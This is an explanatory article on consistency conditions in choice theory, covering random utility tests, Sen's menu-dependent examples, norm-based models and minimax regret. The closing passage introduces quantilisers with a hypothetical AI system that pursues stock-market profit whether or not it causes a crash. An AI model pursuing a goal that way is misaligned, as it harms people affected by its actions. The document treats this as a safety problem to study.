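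Statistical methods can also affect whether people's choices appear inconsistent. In *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) aim to identify the pitfalls of a common measure of context effects. They note that other researchers who reanalysed older experiments with proper methods found little evidence that people violate transitivity.

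Long menus can also make people more likely to choose nothing. Strzalecki and Im both cite a supermarket experiment in which 30% of customers bought jam from a display of six varieties, but only 3% bought from a display of 24, so the share who bought nothing rose from 70% to 97%. This increase breaks regularity if the larger display included all six varieties from the smaller one and the two groups of customers had similar tastes.

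### How alpha and beta relate to regularity

*The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (Caliari and Petri, 2025) collects passages in which economists call regularity the random counterpart of alpha, or of IIA. Regularity is equivalent to alpha for an agent that always makes the same pick from a given menu, but the comparison can mislead when choices vary.

For example, an experimenter might record only an agent's most frequent choice from each menu and then check whether those choices satisfy alpha. Suppose the agent draws the ranking x, y, z with probability 0.45, y, z, x with probability 0.30, and z, y, x with probability 0.25. The most frequent choice is x from all three options, at 45%, but y from {x, y}, at 55%. These choices violate alpha, even though a random utility model generated them. This cannot happen in Luce's model, because the option with the largest weight is the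 most likely choice from every menu that contains it.

When an agent chooses between two options, it can be sensible to record which one it picks more than half the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider an agent choosing between a sure payment and a gamble, then between two gambles that offer the same prizes with both chances of winning reduced by the same factor. Expected utility theory requires the same preference each time, but the reduction also shrinks the difference in utility. If the noise stays the same size, an option chosen 73% of the time might now be chosen 56% of the time. Comparing these frequencies would wrongly suggest a violation, which comparing majority choices avoids. With three or more options, though, an option can be chosen most often because its rivals split the remaining choices.

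Ties can also lead an agent that satisfies alpha to violate regularity. The agent described earlier, which strictly prefers a to c and c to b but accepts either of a and b, satisfies both alpha and gamma. If it tosses a coin when it accepts two options, it picks a half the time from {a, b} and every time from {a, b, c}, so adding c doubles the probability of a.

Caliari and Petri study such agents in general. In their *general Luce model*, the agent first decides which options in the menu it accepts, then chooses among those using Luce's formula. They prove that the accepted options satisfy alpha and beta if and only if the resulting choices are regular for every set of weights.

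Suppose that alpha and beta hold and the menu grows. If the agent stops accepting x, the probability of x falls to zero. If it still accepts x, alpha implies that it accepted x before, and beta implies that it still accepts everything else it accepted before. The accepted options therefore include all the earlier ones, and perhaps some new ones, so x cannot become more likely.

If alpha fails, some option goes from rejected to accepted as the menu grows, so its probability rises from zero. If alpha holds but beta fails, the agent stops accepting some option y as the menu grows but still accepts x. When y has an enormous weight and every other option has the same tiny weight, the probability of x is close to zero on the smaller menu and jumps once the agent stops accepting y.

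That last step relies on rather strange weights. The job-seeker in the previous section violates beta because she accepts both x and y from {x, y}, but only x+ and y once the better-paid orchestra job x+ is available. Adding x+ would make y more likely if x had a much larger weight than x+, but she prefers x+ to x. With weights of 1 for x and 2 each for x+ and y, adding x+ lowers the probability of y from 67% to 50%, which is consistent with regularity.

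Caliari and Petri therefore also consider only weights that agree with the first stage, meaning that any option the agent accepts weighs more than any option it rejects from the same menu. Such weights exist when the first stage contains no cycles. Path independence then holds if and only if at least one such set of weights makes the choices regular. The job-seeker's choices are path independent, so they can be regular even though her preferences are incomplete.

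### From three options to four

Regularity follows from random utility, but the converse fails once there are four options. The full set of conditions consists of the *Block–Marschak inequalities*. For every menu $A$ and every option x in it,

$$\sum_{B \supseteq A} (-1)^{|B \setminus A|}\, p(x, B) \geq 0.$$

The sum runs over every menu $B$ that contains $A$, including $A$ itself, and a term is subtracted when $B$ has an odd number of options that are not in $A$. Im explains that, in a random utility model, the sum is the probability that $x$ beats everything else in $A$ but loses to everything outside $A$. A probability cannot be negative, so every random utility model satisfies the inequalities, as Henry Block and Jacob Marschak showed in 1960. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, showing that if the set of options is finite, the observer knows the probabilities for every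 menu, and all the inequalities hold, then some random utility model fits.

For three options, regularity is enough. Write $T$ for the full menu {x, y, z}, and give the ranking x, y, z the weight

$$p(y, \{y,z\}) - p(y, T).$$

This is the probability that y beats z without coming first overall. Define the other five weights in the same way. Regularity ensures that none of them is negative. The two rankings that begin with x have a combined weight of

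$$\big[p(y,\{y,z\}) + p(z,\{y,z\})\big] - \big[p(y,T) + p(z,T)\big] = 1 - \big[1 - p(x,T)\big] = p(x,T),$$

which is the correct probability of choosing x from the full menu. Adding the weight of the ranking z, x, y, which is $p(x,\{x,y\}) - p(x,T)$, gives the correct probability for {x, y}. The same works for every other option and pair. For the cameras, the ranking z, x, y would need a weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so no random utility model fits.

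With four options, choices can satisfy regularity even when no random utility model fits them. Suppose an agent picks x half the time from every pair and triple that contains it, but only a quarter of the time from the full menu {x, y, z, w}. It divides the remaining probability equally among the other options, and chooses uniformly from menus without x. Regularity holds because adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen.

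No random utility model fits these probabilities. In such a model, the rankings that put x above y must have a total probability of 0.5. Adding z leaves x at 0.5, so x must also beat z in all of these rankings, ignoring any with zero probability. Adding w instead also leaves x at 0.5, so x must beat w in all of them too. So x should be chosen from the full menu with probability 0.5, but the actual probability is 0.25. The corresponding Block–Marschak sum is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25.

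McClellon (2015), in *Non-Additive Random Utility Functions*, interprets this inequality to mean that adding z to {x, y} must reduce the probability of x by at least as much as adding z to {x, y, w} does. In the larger menu, w is already above x in some rankings, so there are fewer rankings in which adding z can displace x. The agent above violates this condition because adding z doesn't change the probability of x in the smaller menu but reduces it by 0.25 in the larger one. According to Im, regularity and this condition together are enough for four options. Strzalecki comments that the conditions for larger sets are hard to interpret.

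Even complete data may leave the rankings uncertain. In an example from Im, one agent draws the ranking y, x, w, z or x, y, z, w with equal probability. Another draws y, x, z, w or x, y, w, z, also with equal probability. When y ranks above x, the first agent ranks w above z, while the second ranks z above w. No single choice from a menu can reveal this difference, because the two agents have identical choice probabilities in every menu.

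### Measuring the distance from random utility

Experiments seldom cover every menu, but partial records can still refute random utility. Border (2007), in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, considers an agent that chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each with probability 3/4. Any ranking that puts z above x must also put z above y or y above x. Each of those has probability 1/4, so under random utility the agent could choose z over x with probability at most 1/2, which contradicts the 3/4.

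A cycle among three options, with the same probability for each pairwise choice, is compatible with random utility as long as that probability does not exceed 2/3. An agent that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time, might therefore be drawing a transitive ranking every time it chooses.

Border also presents a general test by Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter. Under random utility, the probabilities of any list of choices from the observed menus cannot add up to more than the largest number of those choices that a single ranking would make. Border's cycle fails this test because the probabilities of its three choices add up to 2.25, and a single ranking would make at most two of those choices.

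A geometric version of the test also measures the size of the violation. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, treat the choice probabilities from all the observed menus as the coordinates of a single point. A fixed ranking gives a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. These points are the corners of a *polytope*, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A random utility model is a weighted average of rankings, so its point lies somewhere in the polytope. If $\hat p$ is the point given by the observed frequencies and $\mathcal P$ is the polytope, the test solves

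$$\min_{p \in \mathcal P} \lVert \hat p - p \rVert^2.$$

This finds the point in the polytope nearest to the observed point. The distance between the two is zero exactly when some random utility model fits the observed frequencies. For the camera choices from {x, y} and {x, y, z}, the nearest point gives x a probability of about 0.543 in both menus, and the distance is about 0.093. The distance depends on which menus the experimenter offers, so comparing two agents requires giving them the same menus.

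The calculation gets difficult because $n$ options have $n!$ rankings, which is 6 for three options, about 3.6 million for ten, and about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ for 25. Some methods avoid listing all the rankings, but Chang and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a point belongs to the polytope is *NP-hard*. This means that a method that solved every case in polynomial time would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Their proof uses records of choices from every pair of options, for which finding the best single ranking is already known to be hard.

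A complete record is easier to check because the observer can compute the Block–Marschak sums directly. There are $n2^{n-1}$ sums, or 5,120 for ten options. Chang and colleagues apply the same inequalities to incomplete records by treating the probabilities for the missing menus as unknowns. In another method, they represent each ranking as a path through a network, starting from the empty set and adding one option at a time.

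Sampling error can push the observed frequencies outside the polytope even when the agent's true probabilities lie inside it. To judge whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, researchers resample the data many times and repeat the projection each time, so speed matters. Chang and colleagues cut the time from 57 hours to 25 minutes for one set of human choices with 25 options. Random subsets of about half the options generally gave weaker evidence against random utility than the full set, so a small experiment may miss a violation. Chang and colleagues also tested two language models, and both failed.

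### Sensible ways to break regularity

An agent can fail this test and still choose well. Strzalecki gives an example with two equally likely states of the world and the following payoffs.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 |
| y | 1 | 1 |
| z | 2 | 0 |

The agent can pay 0.75 to learn the state before choosing. When only x and y are available, an informed agent averages 1.5, or 0.75 after the cost. Taking y without learning the state yields 1, so the agent does that instead. When z is also available, an informed agent can always get 2, or 1.25 after the cost. The agent therefore pays to learn the state and picks x half the time, although it never picked x when z was unavailable. The example assumes that an uninformed agent takes y, although x also averages 1. Raising the payoff of y to 1.1 would break the tie without changing the rest of the argument.

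*Deliberately Stochastic* studies agents that randomise on purpose to hedge. Options can complement one another for these agents, so x may become more attractive when z is available to mix with it. This kind of random choice necessarily violates regularity.

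## Norms and information that make the menu matter

Strzalecki's agent pays for information only when z is available. An observer who saw these choices but not the payoffs could easily mistake them for confusion. Sen's argument against purely internal consistency is that the same difficulty arises for every pattern of choice unless the observer knows something about the agent's aims, values or norms.

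Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, finds two claims in this argument. The negative claim is that no consistency condition, not even alpha, binds rational agents without exception. The positive claim is that a condition binds an agent only given some assumptions about the agent's preferences. Someone could accept the positive claim and still think rational agents always satisfy alpha, provided the observer describes the options as the agent sees them. Baccelli leans towards this view.

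Sen (2012) answers yes to the question in his title, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, but accepts that economists have pragmatic reasons to keep using conditions of internal consistency.

### The apple, the cake and the tea

Sen's cases all have the same form as the switch from pie to brownies. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote the best-known case at length in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. In it, a dinner guest can take the last apple from the fruit basket or take nothing, and she takes nothing out of politeness. If the basket held two apples, she would take one.

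Another guest likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice, so he takes the second largest. With the slices numbered from smallest to largest, he takes slice 1 from {1, 2}, slice 2 from {1, 2, 3}, and slice 3 from {1, 2, 3, 4}. The apple guest violates alpha only when the basket gets down to one apple, but the cake guest violates it whenever someone removes the largest slice and leaves at least two. He also violates gamma, because he takes slice 1 from {1, 2} and from {1, 3} but not from {1, 2, 3}. His behaviour is still quite orderly, since removing a slice smaller than the one he takes never changes his choice. Sen calls choices like these positional because they depend on an option's place in the menu.

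In the tea case, by contrast, the chooser learns something from the menu. A distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. If the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home, because the offer has changed her opinion of her host, though not of tea. The diner who orders steak on seeing frog's legs on the menu reasons in the same way, but learns something good about the restaurant. Sen describes such menus as having epistemic value.

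Sen also discusses people who care about the act of choosing. Someone who is fasting turns down a good meal. If there is hardly any food in the house, going without means little as a fast, and the same person may eat what there is. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen adds the case of a government that bans every newspaper but its own. A reader who would have chosen the government's paper from a full newsstand may now refuse to read any paper. *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) explains Sen's distinction between culmination outcomes, such as having a newspaper, and comprehensive outcomes, which include the process of choosing. The reader objects to the process, because the government has made the choice for her.

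Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, separate norms from information by asking whether one can state the agent's concern without mentioning the menu. One can do so for the woman invited to tea, who doesn't want to mix with drug users and only learns from the menu that her host is one. But the rule against taking the last apple makes no sense without reference to what else is in the basket. By this test the newspaper reader belongs with the apple guest, since nobody can protest against a ban without caring about what the government banned.

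Baccelli objects that the tea case depends on the order of the invitations. If the acquaintance offers tea or cocaine first and later offers only tea, the woman will stay at home both times, and alpha holds. A choice function doesn't specify an order, so on Baccelli's view it should describe an agent who has already learned everything there is to learn from the menus. Baccelli admits that this treats the menus as partial information about a single real situation. One could equally treat each menu as a separate hypothetical situation, in which the agent knows only what can be learned from that menu. That seems the better reading for an agent with no memory of its other choices, such as a language model that meets each menu in a fresh conversation. Such an agent would still reverse its choice, whatever the order of the menus.

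Sometimes the menu does not determine the choice. Jullien imagines a party guest, Mike, who has three chances to take the last apple. He accepts it when the host hands it to him, leaves it when it is on the plate, and refuses it when a drunk guest holds it out and yells "to hell with good manners". The menu is {apple, nothing} every time, so no choice function can describe what Mike does.

To defend Sen's positive claim, Baccelli imagines a twin for each of these people, with the same beliefs and the same pattern of choices but without the concern that explains the pattern. The apple guest's twin doesn't care about manners, but she still takes an apple from a basket of two and leaves a single apple alone. Only her choices look incoherent, even though the guest's are identical, so the difference must come from what the two of them want.

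### Describing the options in full

The main reply to Sen, made by Brandt and Harrenstein, is that such examples describe the options incompletely. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that a description should include every identifying feature relevant to the decision. It need not mention the norm itself, but it should include whether a slice of cake is the largest, because the cake guest needs that fact to apply his rule. Under fuller descriptions, what seemed to be the same option on both menus is two different options.

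| Option | On the smaller menu | On the larger menu |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | the last apple | one of two apples |
| Slice 2 | the largest slice | the second-largest slice |
| Tea | tea with a host who may have cocaine | tea with a host who has cocaine |
| Government newspaper | the only legal newspaper | one newspaper among several |

The apple guest's choices now fit a single ranking, with one of two apples above nothing and nothing above the last apple. The cake guest's choices also fit a single ranking, because that guest always chooses the second-largest slice. Baccelli points out that alpha still rules out some choices here. A guest who took the second-largest of three slices but the largest of two would violate it even with the slices described by rank.

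For people who care about the act of choosing, Baccelli suggests looking at choices between menus. The fasting person wants to be the one who decides not to eat, so he would prefer a full larder to an empty one, however many other larders were on offer. His choices between larders satisfy alpha, although his choices of what to eat do not.

This reply can explain too much. Suppose we include the whole menu in the description of each option, so that an apple from a basket of two and an apple from a basket of three are different options. Then no option appears on more than one menu, so no menu lies inside a larger one and alpha never applies. A ranking that fits the choices also always exists, because we can place whatever the agent chose from each menu above whatever it rejected there, and no other menu can contradict this. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that violations are logically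 impossible under such descriptions, so the conditions lose their interest.

Sen anticipated the problem in a passage that Jullien quotes. He allows that tea is in a sense no longer the same option once cocaine is also on the menu, but he calls defining options by their menu "quite hopeless in invoking inter-menu consistency".

Bhattacharyya and colleagues show what lies between the bare description and the full one. For each option x, they suppose that we know which menus make no relevant difference to choosing it, and write

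$$(x, A) \sim_x (x, B)$$

when choosing x from $A$ is indistinguishable from choosing x from $B$ in the respects the agent cares about. Each redescribed option consists of x together with a class of menus that are equivalent in this sense. If all menus are equivalent, we have the original theory. If no two are, any choices at all fit a ranking. They prove that redescription never creates a violation of alpha, the weak axiom or the existence of a ranking, and may remove one.

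For the guest who is too polite to take the last apple, baskets of two, three or ten apples are equivalent, but a basket of one is different. Politeness explains why she would leave a single apple, but not why she would take one from a basket of two and none from a basket of three.

But the observer must already know about the guest's manners to distinguish the options correctly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore think that the reply supports Sen. When choices violate alpha, the observer has refuted a combination of two hypotheses: that the options as described capture everything the agent cares about, and that the agent satisfies alpha under that description. The observer cannot tell from the choices which hypothesis is false, and can conclude only that the agent is incoherent if the description is complete. This seems right, and it applies equally to an agent that passes, since too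 fine a description can hide incoherence, just as too coarse a description can make a coherent agent look incoherent.

### Home, Rome or the mountains

One way to keep redescription from excusing every violation of alpha is to restrict which differences between outcomes count. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. People can reasonably care whether they are taking the last apple, so taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different outcomes. But a buyer presumably has no good reason to care whether a camera sits next to an overpriced copy of itself, at least if the copy tells the buyer nothing new. A buyer who switches cameras because of such a decoy would still violate alpha.

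An example from the philosopher John Broome is a good test of this proposal. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, so he must violate alpha when he chooses among all three options.

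Maurice can reply that there are two ways of staying at home. From best to worst, his ranking is:

1. home when the only alternative is Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home when the only alternative is mountaineering

This ranking is transitive and explains all three of his choices. But suppose Maurice also says that he prefers mountaineering to the outcome of staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. That makes a new cycle out of the first three outcomes. His choices could never reveal this extra preference, because once mountaineering is available, Rome is not the only alternative. Gustafsson calls such preferences non-practical. They make it hard to show that cycles are irrational by describing a series of trades that exploits them, because the trades could not take place.

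Gustafsson answers by asking what Maurice may reasonably care about. The two ways of staying at home differ in what the alternative is and in whether Maurice is a coward, and Gustafsson thinks only the cowardice can matter. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome is then the same outcome as staying at home without being a coward, and Maurice could face a choice between that outcome and mountaineering. For example, he might have come back last week from a much harder climb and have nothing left to prove. If he would now happily stay at home, there is no cycle, and his original three choices were fine. If he would still go mountaineering, he has a cycle among outcomes he can actually choose between, which Gustafsson counts as irrational.

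So under the restriction, Maurice's choices pass in one version of the story and fail in the other, and a useful condition should be able to distinguish such cases. The distinction depends on a judgement about which concerns are reasonable, and Gustafsson defends the judgement about Maurice only as plausible. Someone might insist that what Maurice turned down matters to him in its own right, much as it does to the newspaper reader. Broome used the example to argue that consistency conditions place no real limits on an agent unless rationality also rules out some preferences directly. This is close to Sen's positive claim, but Sen needs to know only what the agent cares about, while Broome and Gustafsson also need to know what it would be rational to care about.

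Gustafsson also considers whether the principle might merge outcomes that should stay distinct. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. If rationality requires indifference between cups that taste the same, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, yet one is not the same as three. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because only the one-lump cup tastes different from a three-lump cup.

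### Choosing under a norm

Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and change what counts as available. Their model represents a norm as a list of forbidden choices, each consisting of a menu and an option that the agent must not take from it. For the apple guest, the list has a single entry, which forbids the apple when the menu is {nothing, apple}. The norm must always permit at least one option. Write $P(S)$ for the options it permits from menu $S$. A relation $R$, read as "at least as good as", explains the choices under the norm if, for every menu,

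$$C(S) = \{x \in P(S) : x \mathrel{R} y \text{ for all } y \in P(S)\}.$$

The agent has to choose the best permitted option, and a forbidden one may be better. So when the guest leaves the last apple, we can't infer from her choice how much she likes apples.

Bossert and Suzumura then ask when such a relation exists. An option x is revealed at least as good as y if the agent accepts x from some menu in which the norm permits y. The necessary and sufficient condition is that the agent accepts x from a menu $S$ whenever the norm permits x in $S$ and x is revealed at least as good as every option permitted in $S$. It is necessary because any relation that explains the choices must include all the revealed comparisons. It is sufficient because, when it holds, the revealed comparisons themselves form such a relation.

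A modified form of alpha follows directly:

$$\text{if } P(A) \subseteq P(B), \text{ then } C(B) \cap P(A) \subseteq C(A).$$

If the agent accepts x from $B$, then x is revealed at least as good as every option permitted in $B$, and those options include everything permitted in $A$. So if the norm permits x in $A$, the agent must also accept x from $A$. Gamma carries over to permitted options in the same way.

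These conditions guarantee a relation, but it may not be transitive. To get a ranking, Bossert and Suzumura strengthen the condition to cover chains of revealed comparisons, as the generalised axiom of revealed preference does. The stronger condition restores beta for permitted options. They also study an intermediate version, in which the relation may leave some pairs unranked and need not be transitive, but no cycle may contain a strict preference. If the relation ranks every pair, this version is the same as the ranking version. When no choices are forbidden, all three versions reduce to the standard theory.

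The model has the same weakness as free redescription. Bossert and Suzumura place no limit on where the norm comes from, so an observer could see the choices first and then declare that the norm forbids everything the agent rejected. The agent would then have accepted every permitted option, and indifference between all options would fit the data perfectly. The model rules out some behaviour only if the observer fixes the norm in advance.

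Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people do not always obey norms. A guest who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. The model treats a forbidden option as unavailable, so it cannot represent a guest who weighs his manners against his appetite. Some concerns about the menu also don't forbid anything. In an older example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, an arbitrator regards no particular settlement as off limits, but looks at how far each side falls short of its best possible result and changes the settlement when one side's best possible result gets worse. Redescribing the options can handle both cases, because the last mango and a settlement that leaves one side with no shortfall then each have their own place in the ranking.

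In his 1997 paper, Sen had already described a person who first narrows the menu to the options she considers permissible and then picks one of them, provided she prefers none of the others to it. Bossert and Suzumura's model is stricter, because the chosen option must be at least as good as every other permitted option. The job-seeker who cannot rank the orchestra against the law firm would fit Sen's version, even if she also had a rule against taking certain offers.

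Other models build in a particular norm. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner's 1996 rule selects the second-best option when there is a single best one, and all the best options when several tie. It suits the cake guest but does not fit every case of politeness. Bossert and Suzumura point out that a guest who prefers apples to oranges and finds one of each in the basket has no reason of politeness to take the orange, because the other guests may prefer oranges. Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu have characterised agents who always take the middle option, as well as agents who protest by choosing nothing when only one option remains.

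### Menus as evidence

The tea case needs a different model, because no norm forbids going to tea. Bossert and Suzumura, summarising Bossert's earlier work, separate the options on the menu from the outcomes the woman cares about. She ranks tea in a house without cocaine first, staying at home second, tea in a house with cocaine third, and taking cocaine last. When the host offers only tea, accepting could lead to tea in either kind of house, but when the host also offers cocaine, accepting tea can only lead to tea in a house with cocaine.

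Bossert works with sets of possible outcomes and no probabilities, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that the idea also works with probabilities. Suppose that staying at home is worth 0 to her, tea in a house without cocaine 1, and tea in a house with it −3. If she thinks there is a probability $q$ that the host has cocaine, going to tea is worth

$$(1 - q) \times 1 + q \times (-3) = 1 - 4q,$$

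so she accepts whenever $q$ is below 1/4. At first she might put it at 10%, which makes the visit worth 0.6. The offer of cocaine raises $q$ to 1 and lowers the value of the visit to −3, so she stays at home.

In this model, her values stay fixed while her beliefs change. Her preferences over uncertain prospects form a complete and transitive ranking, so alpha and beta both hold once we describe each option as a prospect. The menu can affect her choice only through $q$. If a neighbour had told her about the cocaine, she would have stayed at home even if the host had offered only tea.

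## Decision rules that break the conditions

An agent's decision rule can also make its choices depend on the menu, even when the menu gives it no information and no norm forbids any option. People have proposed several such rules, and some of them look sensible.

### Minimax regret

Suppose a planner knows what each option would pay in each possible state of the world but has no idea how likely the states are. The *regret* of an option in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff that anything on the menu gives in that state. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If $u(x,s)$ is the payoff of option x in state s, the rule solves

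$$\min_{x \in M} \; \max_{s} \; \Big[ \max_{y \in M} u(y,s) - u(x,s) \Big]$$

for the menu $M$. Take three options and two states.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 |
| b | 4 | 4 |
| c | 0 | 12 |

Each cell below gives an option's regret in state 1, then in state 2.

| Menu | a | b | c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0, 4 | 6, 0 | – | a |
| {a, c} | 0, 12 | – | 10, 0 | c |
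| {b, c} | – | 0, 8 | 4, 0 | c |
| {a, b, c} | 0, 12 | 6, 8 | 10, 0 | b |

The agent's choices from pairs rank c first, a second and b last. When offered all three, it chooses b, because b's largest regret is 8, compared with 10 for c and 12 for a. Removing either a or c makes the agent stop choosing b, so alpha fails. Gamma also fails, because the agent chooses c from both pairs that contain c but not from the full menu.

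With two states, choices from pairs always look this orderly. If neither option is better in both states, each option's largest regret is the amount by which it falls short in the state where it does worse than the other, so the rule picks the option with the higher total payoff. Here the totals are 12 for c, 10 for a and 8 for b. To an experimenter who offered only pairs, the agent would seem to maximise its average payoff and consider the two states equally likely. With three states, even choices from pairs can form a cycle. The rule picks (0, 1, 3) over (1, 3, 0), (1, 3, 0) over (3, 0, 1), and (3, 0, 1) over (0, 1, 3).

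Beta fails when a new option breaks a tie. When offered only (4, 4) and (2, 6), the agent accepts both because each has a largest regret of 2. Adding (5, 0) raises the largest regret of (2, 6) to 3 and leaves that of (4, 4) at 2, so the agent now accepts only (4, 4).

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give two reasons why planners like minimax regret. It needs no probabilities, which are hard to defend when nobody knows, say, whether British homes will be heated by hydrogen or by heat pumps. It is also cautious without basing the whole decision on one disastrous scenario. A planner who minimised the worst possible cost might choose a policy for a tiny improvement in a scenario where every policy does terribly, and give up large gains everywhere else. Regret excludes the part of the cost that no available option could have prevented. Britain's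 National Grid uses a minimax regret analysis each year to help decide which network projects to start.

Maximising the worst payoff, however, satisfies alpha. In the example, the worst payoffs of a, b and c are 0, 4 and 0 on any menu, so an agent following this rule takes b whenever it is available. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same contrast with a player, Ida, who has only a rough idea of what her opponent will do. As a regret minimiser, she accepts u, m and c from a menu of four actions. When u becomes unavailable, she accepts only c, although nothing about m has changed.

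This means a planner's choice of projects can depend on whether a project they won't build is available. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, the costs of projects X, Y and Z are additive, yet the rule selects only Y when Z is available and both X and Y when Z is unavailable.

They also prove that if an option is the single best one in at least one state, someone can get it chosen by adding a suitable new option to the menu. Adding (20, −10) to {a, b, c} makes the rule choose a, and adding (−10, 24) instead makes it choose c. The agent never takes the added option. A firm bidding for a contract could exploit this by submitting a second bid that has no chance of winning. Anderson and Zachary point out that measuring regret against the median payoff instead of the best one makes this manipulation harder, but the rule still violates alpha. In the example, the agent would still take b from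 all three options and a from {a, b}.

Only some new options can have this effect. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, characterises the rule by conditions on choice. One condition applies when, in each state, at least one existing option is at least as good as the new one. Adding the new option then changes nothing unless the agent chooses it. Such an option never raises the best payoff in any state, so it does not change the other options' regrets. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps this condition unchanged when it characterises a version of the rule for agents who receive data before acting.

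An agent with definite probabilities can avoid the problem by minimising its average regret, but this is the same as maximising its average payoff, because the best payoff in each state is a constant that all the options share. Anderson and Zachary prove that no other way of combining regrets avoids the problem. If a rule depends continuously on the regrets, never rewards a larger regret, and never lets a third option's costs affect the comparison of two others, then it minimises expected cost for some assignment of probabilities to the states. Stoye reasons in the other direction, treating this kind of menu dependence as the behavioural mark of *ambiguity*, meaning doubt about what the probabilities are.

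The choice of b is also odd because no probabilities for the two states would make it the best of the three. It beats a on average only if the probability of state 1 is below 0.4, and beats c only if that probability is above 2/3. Tossing a fair coin between a and c gives average payoffs of 5 and 6 in the two states, both higher than b's. An agent that could randomise, and judged each mixture by its average payoffs, would take a with probability 5/11 and c with probability 6/11, and would never take b from the full menu. Its choices in this example would also satisfy regularity.

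Randomising doesn't always prevent violations, however. When offered only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same agent chooses each half the time. Adding (10, −100) to the menu raises the probability that it chooses (1, 0) to about 93%.

### Distance from the worst option

Minimax regret cannot explain why an inferior camera on the shelf would help sell a better one, because a dominated option never changes the regrets of the others. In *Maximin Safety*, Gulko and Leung (2015) propose a mirror-image rule that can. An option's *safety* in a state is the gap between its payoff and the worst payoff on the menu in that state, and the agent picks the option whose smallest safety across states is largest.

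In their example, a travel camera is worth 4 whether the buyer goes on safari or to the World Cup, and a sports camera is worth 2 on safari and 6 at the World Cup. Each camera is the worst available in one of the two cases, so both have a smallest safety of 0 and the buyer accepts either. The shop then adds an obsolete travel camera worth 3 in both cases. The newer travel camera is never the worst of the three, so its smallest safety rises to 1 and the buyer accepts only that one, which violates beta. In another of their examples, adding a decoy reverses a strict preference, which violates alpha.

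Gulko and Leung motivate the rule with hunters running from a bear, who need only outrun the slowest of the group. The rule makes sense for the hunters, or for a contestant who will be eliminated for coming last, but less sense for someone buying a camera, who gains nothing from a worse camera being available. They offer it partly as a description of how people behave, and cite an experiment in which 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over $6 in cash. When an ugly pen was also on offer, 46% of 115 other people chose the good pen. That rise is about one and a half standard errors, so on its own it is weak evidence.

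### Best under some weighting

Someone with two aims may not know how much each matters. One cautious response is to accept every option that would be best under at least one admissible weighting of the aims. The flat-hunter who accepts any flat that comes first on rent or on journey time follows this rule with only two admissible weightings, one that counts only rent and one that counts only journey time.

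Suppose instead that every weighting is admissible. Option x scores 4 on both aims, y scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, and z scores 0 and 10. If the first aim has weight $w$, between 0 and 1, the totals are

$$x: 4, \qquad y: 10w, \qquad z: 10(1-w).$$

From {x, y}, the agent accepts both options, because x is best when $w$ is below 0.4 and y is best when $w$ is above 0.4. From {x, z}, it accepts x because x is best when $w$ is above 0.6. From the full menu, it accepts only y and z, because x would be best only if $w$ were both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, which is impossible.

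Gamma fails because the agent accepts x from both pairs but not from their union. Beta also fails, because the agent accepts both x and y from {x, y} but keeps only y of the two when z is added. Alpha always holds under this rule, because an option that is best on a menu under some weighting is still best under that weighting after other options are removed.

Rejecting x, the only compromise, can be defended if the agent can toss a coin, because a fair coin between y and z yields an average of 5 on each aim, which is better than x. An option scoring $t$ on both aims survives exactly when $t$ is at least 5. This defence is weaker if the two aims are the welfare of two people and it matters that neither ends up with nothing. An agent with incomplete preferences could keep x by rejecting an option only when a single rival beats it under every weighting, because neither y nor z beats x in this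 way.

Whether regularity holds depends on how the agent picks among the options it accepts. If it draws a weighting from a fixed distribution and takes the best option under that weighting, it follows a random utility model, so regularity holds. If it picks uniformly at random from the acceptable options, regularity can fail. For example, suppose there is also an option v that scores 5 and 3.5. Without z, the agent accepts v, x and y, so it chooses y with probability 1/3. Adding z makes v and x unacceptable, leaving y and z, so the probability of choosing y rises to 1/2.

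### Quantilising

An agent that maximises a badly specified goal can do great damage. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, proposed a more modest agent called a *quantiliser*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

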